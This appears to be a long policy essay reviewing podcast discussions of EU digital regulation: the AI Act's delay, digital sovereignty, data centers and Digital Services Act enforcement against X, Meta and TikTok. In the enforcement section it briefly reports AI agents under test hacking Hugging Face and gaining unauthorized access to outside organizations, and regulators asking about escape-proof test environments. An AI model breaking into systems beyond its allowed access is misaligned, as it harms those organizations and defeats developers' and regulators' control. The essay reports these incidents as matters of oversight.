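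The Commission presented this as simplification. It estimated that the measures could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, according to Capacity's *The impact of delaying the EU AI Act* (2025), and said companies could spend the time they saved on innovation. Its case for the delay was fairly strong, because without standards a company has to guess what a regulator will accept. But the savings figure doesn't measure the effect on other people. If the high-risk rules start later, a job applicant whom a hiring program rejects in the meantime cannot count on the Act's checks for biased data.

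On 23 November the show discussed the package in *What Is Europe Trying to Achieve With Its Omnibus and Sovereignty Push?* (Jahangir, 2025). The guests were Leevi Saari, EU policy fellow at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the power of large technology companies, and Julia Smakman, a senior researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute. The transcript is listed as "forthcoming" on the episode page, so what either guest argued in the 28-minute conversation cannot yet be checked against it.

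The page contrasts the Commission's case with the view of civil society groups, which called the package the "biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". The show notes in Tech Policy Press' *What Is Europe Trying to Achieve With Its Omnibus and Sovereignty Push?* (2025) add the objection that the Omnibus appeared to shift power toward large technology companies when European leaders had just held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin.

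Combining the delay with the Omnibus's other changes was also risky. Caroli (2025), in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, argued that a separate proposal could have secured the postponement first. If Parliament and the Council did not approve the Omnibus by 2 August 2026, the original rules would apply for a few months and then stop. This was a reasonable concern because Parliament had needed almost nine months just to settle its position on an earlier sustainability simplification package.

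The negotiators reached a deal on the AI part in May 2026, and the amendment became law in July, only weeks before the deadline. It postponed many of the high-risk rules to December 2027. Bertuzzi had correctly predicted a delay but expected it to be about four months shorter. The delay was also far longer than the six months Zenner had used as an example, and it came with the wider reopening of digital law that Zenner had opposed. The fight over the GDPR continued. In July 2026 the newsletter of Tech Policy Press (2026) featured a warning from Aida Ponce Del Castillo, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, that changes to the GDPR's basic concepts would have effects well beyond privacy law.

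### Digital sovereignty

Guests on the show agreed that Europe depends too much on American technology, but they meant different things by sovereignty. For Zenner, it meant finding where Europe relies on a single foreign supplier and developing alternatives, either in Europe or with trusted partners. Zenner rejected protectionism and opposed spending public money on European browsers or social networks that nobody would use. Zenner wanted Europe to build on fields where it was already strong, such as quantum technology and biotech.

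The right choice of provider also depended on how sensitive the data was. Zenner criticized a German intelligence agency for making a deal with an American technology company, because the US CLOUD Act can force American companies to hand over data they store in Europe. For less sensitive data, an American cloud with good safeguards might be acceptable.

#### Data centers

By 2026 the Commission's plans for sovereignty included tripling Europe's data center capacity within five to seven years. Jahangir discussed the plan on 31 May with Nico Schmidt of the journalism group Investigate Europe and Christiaan van Veen of Leitmotiv, a Dutch research and policy consultancy. In *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box* (Jahangir, 2026), Schmidt described how an EU measure requiring data centers to report their energy and water use came to include a clause that keeps the figures for individual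 sites secret. Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope had proposed the clause, and the Commission adopted it almost word for word.

The Netherlands did publish its reports. Van Veen estimated that about 160 Dutch data centers had to report for 2024, but the authorities received only 104 reports. Those that gave figures were using about a third of their electrical capacity on average. This casts doubt on the need for rapid expansion, although the figure covers only the data centers that reported it. Van Veen mainly complained that nobody has complete data, and wanted a moratorium on large new data centers until governments knew more.

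The Commission went ahead with its technology sovereignty package three days later. Parliament and the Council still had to negotiate its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, according to *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day.

#### "Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?"

The episode of 12 July 2026 was a debate about *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario that eight people had published in June. In the story, Europe falls behind in AI, loses access to the best American models in 2029, and by 2031 has a hollowed-out economy and little political influence. Within days of the scenario's publication, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign users' access to its most advanced models.

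Maximilian Negele, a research affiliate at an Oxford University program on AI governance, co-wrote the scenario *Europe 2031*. In *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (Jahangir, 2026), he defined sovereignty by asking whether someone else can "pull the rug from under you". A country can have a successful AI industry and still fail that test. *Europe 2031* recommends that about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity should be in Europe by 2031. Negele preferred European owners but would accept American ones, because Europe could threaten to shut down the machines if Washington cut off Europe's access to models.

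Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, also worried about dependence but thought this plan would make Europe more dependent. Kaltheuner said the new data centers would need as much electricity as Germany used in 2024. American companies would own much of the equipment, and Kaltheuner doubted that legal guarantees would keep it running in a political crisis. Similarly, many Europeans had once assumed that trade in energy would prevent a conflict with Russia.

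Kaltheuner also defined sovereignty more broadly, to include who earns the money. The Swedish coding start-up Lovable builds on Anthropic's models and runs mainly on Google's cloud, so it depends on companies that want to enter its market. DeepL, a German translation company, has its own models but recently made a deal with Amazon's cloud business, which Kaltheuner considered the best choice for a company with customers around the world. More European start-ups and more use of AI would not change this. Kaltheuner wanted regulators to make it easy to switch between providers, and to ask whether the same company should be allowed to sell cloud services, models and applications.

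The two disagreed most about the future of the market. Kaltheuner argued that the scenario relies on several assumptions, including that the best models will keep pulling ahead and will earn most of the profits. If models become interchangeable, the profits may go to the owners of the data centers, and under Negele's plan many of those owners would be American. Negele replied that Europe would still need computing power, because it determines how much anyone can use the models. Negele was open to more regulation of the market but gave priority to general economic reforms, such as better access to capital and easier immigration for engineers.

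The Anthropic order supports Negele's premise that access can disappear overnight, but it is weaker evidence for the proposed remedy of data centers in Europe. Washington restricted the models themselves, so European data centers would not have restored access. They would only have given Europe bargaining power, and only if European governments were willing to confront the American owners.

### Enforcement since August 2026

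In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then disclosed that the agent was running on its models, which it had been testing for hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. Hendrix discussed the incident on 26 July with Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations and Graham Webster of Stanford University. *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) is about the United States and China, which both guests considered essential to any global agreement on AI. Nobody mentioned the AI Act, although the Commission would gain the power to enforce it a week later. Tech Policy Press covered those powers in an article by Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI.

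Anthropic disclosed a similar problem, in which its model Claude gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July.

Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to compel developers to cooperate. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyberattacks, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks the office polices. A lawyer told The Next Web that developers can be fined just for refusing to answer a request for information or blocking the evaluation of a model, and American companies are not exempt. Before August the office had to rely more on persuasion. It asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed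 in June.

The Commission used the new powers within weeks. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the news site Euractiv that it had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She did not name the developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the demand as the first step to enforce the Act against them. Bertuzzi had thought such a step possible about a year earlier.

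Voss complained to Bertuzzi in August that the AI Office still lacked capacity, and wanted it to coordinate with the officials who regulate platforms, much as Zenner had the year before. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, feared that the hacks would lead the office to neglect other risks, such as those to fundamental rights. In October, Uuk (2026) reported criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

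The Commission also had to consider how the US government would react. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump had threatened substantial tariffs. Zenner had described officials who wanted to bargain over the AI Act, and the first serious cases now involved two American companies.

Bertuzzi, who had moved to Euronews, reported on those cases in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Both companies received requests even though they had signed the Code of Practice and were therefore on Bertuzzi's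 "good guys list".

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to do so and could begin proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

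It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both hacks happened during tests. But Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks that arise from development as well as from use. Bloomberg's sources said the hacks could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act applies to such research. If they are right, the AI Office has little power to act against a dangerous model until it is on the market.

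## The Digital Services Act episodes

The Commission began supervising the largest platforms under the DSA about three years before it could enforce the AI Act against model developers. Guests on the DSA episodes could therefore discuss published reports, open investigations and eventually a fine.

The law's central term, "systemic risk", was still unsettled in October 2024. According to the show notes for Tech Policy Press' *Assessing Systemic Risk Under the Digital Services Act* (2024), an episode of 6 October, it was an open question what counts as a systemic risk to society and how a company should assess one. Three weeks later Hendrix raised the subject with Martin Husovec, a law professor at the London School of Economics who had just published a 500-page textbook on the DSA.

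### Martin Husovec on the law's design

In *Unpacking the Principles of the Digital Services Act with Martin Husovec* (Hendrix, 2024), Husovec described the law as "evolution rather than a revolution". It keeps the older European rule that a platform is not liable for a user's post unless it knows about the illegal content and fails to act. The new duties concern how the platform runs its service as a whole. Husovec warned against confusing these duties with liability for individual posts, which would have very different results.

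Regulation usually gives the state more power over companies. Husovec argued that the DSA also gives power to users, who may get little attention from a platform if they live in a small country rather than one of its largest markets. It was difficult to empower users without turning the state into "the new oppressor", so the law gives several jobs to outsiders.

**Trusted flaggers** are organizations that a national regulator certifies to report illegal content. Before the DSA, copyright holders and others made private arrangements with individual platforms, and people who sent false or careless notices rarely faced consequences. Certification is now valid on every platform in every member state, and platforms must handle a trusted flagger's notices first. In return, flaggers must disclose their funding and report on their work. Platforms must also suspend people who repeatedly send baseless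 notices.

Only ten organizations were certified at the time. Husovec worried that the work brought costs and political attacks but no money. State grants would give governments influence over what flaggers look for. Husovec preferred that platforms pay and users decide who gets the money, but had not worked out how to arrange this.

**Out-of-court dispute bodies** hear complaints from users who disagree with a platform's decision, such as the deletion of a post. Their rulings do not bind the platform. Husovec had promoted the idea in earlier research to counter platforms' tendency to delete anything doubtful for fear of liability. Under his plan the losing side paid, so a platform saved money by making good decisions. Under the DSA the user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays even when it was right. Husovec thought this weakened the incentive to decide well, although a platform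 can still avoid the cost by explaining its decision well enough that the user doesn't appeal.

The show returned to these bodies on 8 October 2025 with Thomas Hughes, head of Appeals Centre Europe, and Paddy Leerssen of the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam. The center had ruled on 1,500 disputes and overturned more than three-quarters of the platforms' decisions. That share doesn't measure how often platforms make mistakes because, according to the episode description from Tech Policy Press, the total includes cases in which the platform never supplied the content for review, and users who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case.

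Husovec thought the rules on risk reporting were deliberately vague. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the regulator spends millions writing codes of good practice. The EU instead makes the companies work out what to do and then marks "their homework". Husovec took "systemic" to mean that regulators should look at a platform's procedures and design instead of single posts. Some people read the word as it is used in finance, to mean a danger big enough to make something collapse, but he objected that hate speech and copyright infringement have no common system that could collapse. He said a company unsure which risks to cover should ask civil society groups, since a regulator could hardly blame it for missing a risk that they had overlooked too.

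Husovec called the DSA a good starting point but was not sure it would be enough to protect liberal democracy, which is its aim according to the textbook. He saw an early test in whether people would set up the new institutions, and a harder one in whether ordinary users would use them. He thought the first risk reports, due that November, would probably disappoint most people, and he was more interested in what the reports would look like in three to five years.

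### The first risk reports and audits

A very large platform chooses its own auditor and has to respond to the auditor's recommendations. The Commission can use the annual risk assessment, the audit and the platform's response in an investigation.

Between 22 November and 4 December 2024, 19 of the 25 designated services published their risk assessments for the first time, according to the DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports*. On 23 February 2025, Jahangir discussed them with Hillary Ross of the Global Network Initiative, Magdalena Jozwiak of the DSA Observatory and Svea Windwehr of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The show notes for Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the First Systemic Risk and Audit Reports* (2025) give only the guests and topic of the 39-minute roundtable, and there is no published transcript. A year later, Jozwiak recalled on the show that there had been "a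 real doubt" about whether the Commission would enforce the risk rules boldly.

Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reviews the same documents and calls them an important step, because major platforms had never before had to publish such assessments. But the institute found that most of the reports didn't adequately address how a platform's design creates risk, and were vague about the data and methods behind their conclusions. Without measurements, outsiders can't check a company's claim that a safety feature works.

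The audits had similar weaknesses. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticizes auditors for doing little testing, leaving out matters the Commission was already investigating, and avoiding judgments on recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see. The last gap is especially serious because legislators left these systems off the AI Act's high-risk list, reasoning that the DSA covered them.

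DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that after a critical first audit, X hired a different firm, BDO, instead of working through the recommendations. Audits are a weak check if a company can respond to a critical one by changing auditors.

Later reports did not improve much. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law examined three rounds and concluded in EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) that they were unlikely to make platforms meaningfully accountable. The reports have still been useful as evidence. On 3 December 2026, with Husovec's three to five years already under way, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures to promote investments. According to *Commission preliminarily finds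 Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged through four annual reports.

### How the Commission investigates

On 8 April 2025 Jahangir spoke to Jacob van de Kerkhof, a doctoral researcher at Utrecht University, and Matteo Fabbri, a doctoral candidate at the IMT School in Lucca who had studied the investigation of X. In *What We Don't Know About DSA Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025), Fabbri explained that the Commission usually begins by asking a platform for information, and can make the request a formal order. It can also interview people and search the offices of the platform or its auditor. If it suspects a breach, it opens formal proceedings. It then sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company can reply before the final decision.

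The Commission opened proceedings against X in 2023 on five points. By the summer of 2024 it had preliminary findings on three of them: the paid blue checkmark, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The points about content moderation and complaint handling stayed open. The Commission had started with the breaches that were easiest to prove. Anyone can test whether an archive has a working search function, but it is much harder to show that a platform has done too little about disinformation.

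Fabbri's main complaint was secrecy. The Commission announced most steps in press releases and published the full text of only a few decisions. It would not name the contractors it had hired through a tender worth more than €12 million. In 2023 it refused to give the journalist Alexander Fanta a risk report that was due to be published later, and the European Ombudsman took up the case. The Commission said it had to protect investigations and companies' commercial interests. Fabbri accepted that some information had to stay confidential but said the Commission never explained how these general reasons applied to particular documents.

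Van de Kerkhof said platforms also fear that bad actors could exploit details of how their systems work. But more openness would make the Commission's choices look more legitimate, and might help it explain to Americans why it had started with X. Tech Policy Press reported in January 2026 that American lawmakers had released the Commission's decision on X themselves.

Others besides the Commission can enforce the Act. In the Netherlands, the legal expert Danny Mekić successfully sued X for failing to explain why it had "shadow banned" him (quietly made his account harder to find). Van de Kerkhof also pointed out that the moderation decisions platforms enter in a public EU database do not match the totals in their own transparency reports. At least one set of figures must be wrong, and a regulator could ask the platform which one.

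#### Researchers' access to data

The DSA gives researchers two routes to platform data. Those who study systemic risks can request data already public on the service, such as posts and view counts, in a form they can analyze. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data. Husovec contrasted this with chemical regulation, where the state would collect such data itself. Political debate is too sensitive for that, so the law relies on people outside government.

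Access has been hard to get in practice. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, went to court in Germany to get data from X. On 9 November 2025 the show released a discussion from the Mozilla Festival in Barcelona with Peter Chapman, Brandi Geurkink and LK Seiling, who all work on data access. A Knight-Georgetown Institute report prompted the discussion. The report is about opening up the small share of public platform data that has the most influence on civic life.

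### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. It confirmed the three preliminary findings. The Commission considered the blue checkmark deceptive because anyone could now buy one, when it had once meant that Twitter had verified the account. X also lacked a working advertising archive and blocked researchers from public data. *Brussels Fines Musk's X €120M, Firing Shot in Transatlantic Tech Showdown* (Jahangir, 2025) reported that TikTok avoided a fine over its own advertising archive by agreeing to fix it. "If you comply, you don't get a fine," said Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief.

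Vice President JD Vance had criticized the decision a day before the Commission announced it, accusing the EU of "attacking American companies over garbage". The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had recently said the EU would have to change its digital rules to get lower tariffs on steel and aluminum. By Saturday Elon Musk, who owns X, was calling for the abolition of the EU.

Hendrix discussed the politics on 7 December with Joris van Hoboken, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam and a member of the DSA Observatory's core team. The page for *Unpacking the Politics of the EU's €120M Fine of Musk’s X* (Hendrix, 2025) lists the transcript as "forthcoming", so van Hoboken's views can't be reported here. Mathias Vermeulen of the consultancy AWO gave Jahangir one explanation of the timing. The EU's General Court had just rejected Amazon's challenge to its status as a very large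 platform, and members of the European Parliament wanted an inquiry into whether enforcement was too weak. Vermeulen concluded that pressure inside Europe had mattered more than American politics.

X has since moved toward compliance while fighting the fine. The EU announced on 15 July 2026 that it had accepted X's plan to correct the violations, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry out the plan, which covers transparency and data access.

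X and Musk have also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, in the first challenge to a DSA enforcement action to reach that court. On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to join the case on their side. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the US Department of Justice objects that the Commission reached beyond its territory and looked behind X's corporate structure to Musk personally and to unrelated companies he owns. This could affect other companies too, because the size of a DSA fine depends on whose turnover the Commission counts. The Commission replied that it had "a solid case" (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

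### Two years of full application

In February 2026 Jahangir interviewed Leerssen, Jozwiak and their colleague John Albert, who were about to hold a conference on the DSA in Amsterdam. In *The Digital Services Act is a Lightning Rod for Debate* (Jahangir, 2026), Jozwiak was more optimistic than a year earlier. The Commission had just issued preliminary findings against TikTok, saying its endless feed could put users into "autopilot mode", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". Jozwiak was encouraged that the Commission was willing to challenge a design that TikTok's business depends on.

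Jozwiak pointed to a similar investigation of Meta. Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports that preliminary findings followed in July. In November the Commission challenged TikTok's recommender system for leading users into "rabbit holes" of harmful content. These cases support Jozwiak's view that the Commission had become bolder, but preliminary findings are not final decisions, and X was fined more than a year after the preliminary findings against it.

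Albert was less impressed by the audits. Many auditors found that platforms did not clearly connect their safety measures to the risks they had identified, but still judged the platforms compliant. Nobody had defined what compliance with the risk rules meant.

Leerssen thought lawsuits could do some of what a public regulator can't. He also saw national governments becoming impatient. Spain, France and Greece were considering limits on children's use of social media, and French authorities had raided X's offices. Such measures could conflict with a law meant to apply equally across the EU.

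#### Grok and generative AI

Husovec said in 2024 that the DSA does not necessarily cover a standalone AI chatbot, because it doesn't distribute one user's content to others. A chatbot built into a social network was probably covered, since the network was already subject to the law.

Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built into X, soon tested this distinction. Around the end of 2025, users got it to digitally undress people in photographs, including children, and posted the results. Hendrix discussed the scandal on 4 January 2026 with Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, and the Commission opened an investigation of X that month. On the February episode, Albert said X appeared not to have done a proper risk assessment before launching Grok. Jozwiak noted that the Commission, which had previously concentrated mainly on minors, explicitly named gender-based violence as a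 risk in the case.

Albert's suspicion was well founded. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, although Grok was part of X's service or a closely related system. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle reports that users generated and shared at least 23,000 such images with Grok.

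The investigation was still open in early December 2026, when the AI Act's new ban on "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle questioned whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing one. The new ban covers standalone tools that the DSA may not cover, but the DSA already required X to look for this danger in Grok on its platform.

Leerssen thought the EU was very unlikely to block X altogether, because the DSA allows this only as a last resort and closing a large network would restrict the rights of everyone who uses it.

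### The censorship dispute

The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee (2025) charges that the DSA "imposes global censorship requirements and chills American free speech". It argues that platforms will obey European demands because fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue and regulators can suspend a service in an emergency. The committee began its inquiry in August 2024, when, by its account, then-commissioner Thierry Breton threatened to retaliate against X for broadcasting a live interview with Donald Trump. In *The EU Is Building A Ministry Of Truth*, the American journalist Michael Shellenberger (2025) called the fine on X disguised censorship.

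The fine against X is a poor example of censorship because the company could correct all three violations without deleting any posts. Daphne Keller of Stanford Law School wrote in *The EU's Fine Against X is Not About Speech or Censorship* (Keller, 2025) that X had clearly broken basic legal requirements.

The charge is stronger against the risk rules. Platforms must consider effects on elections and public debate, and legal posts can have such effects. A company that fears a large fine might delete some of these posts to be safe. Husovec saw this danger before the American campaign intensified. He argued that the Commission could ask for neutral changes to a platform's design but must not use risk management to invent new rules about content. In his view, if the design changes failed, only a parliament could decide to make more speech illegal.

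Husovec also responded to German far-right politicians who called trusted flaggers censors. Flaggers report content that is already illegal. But Husovec conceded that choosing which illegal content to pursue is political, and considered this a reason to keep the state out of flaggers' funding.

Leerssen said European researchers had pressed the Commission about free speech for years, and that the DSA gave users new protections against platforms. He called the American version of the criticism exaggerated, and counterproductive because researchers now hesitated to criticize the law for fear of helping its opponents.

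The United States also imposed visa bans on some civil society figures, and Leerssen said critics had singled out the Dutch group Bits of Freedom for attending a session on election safety. Civil society groups had suffered more than academics so far, but Leerssen thought researchers should prepare for the same treatment.
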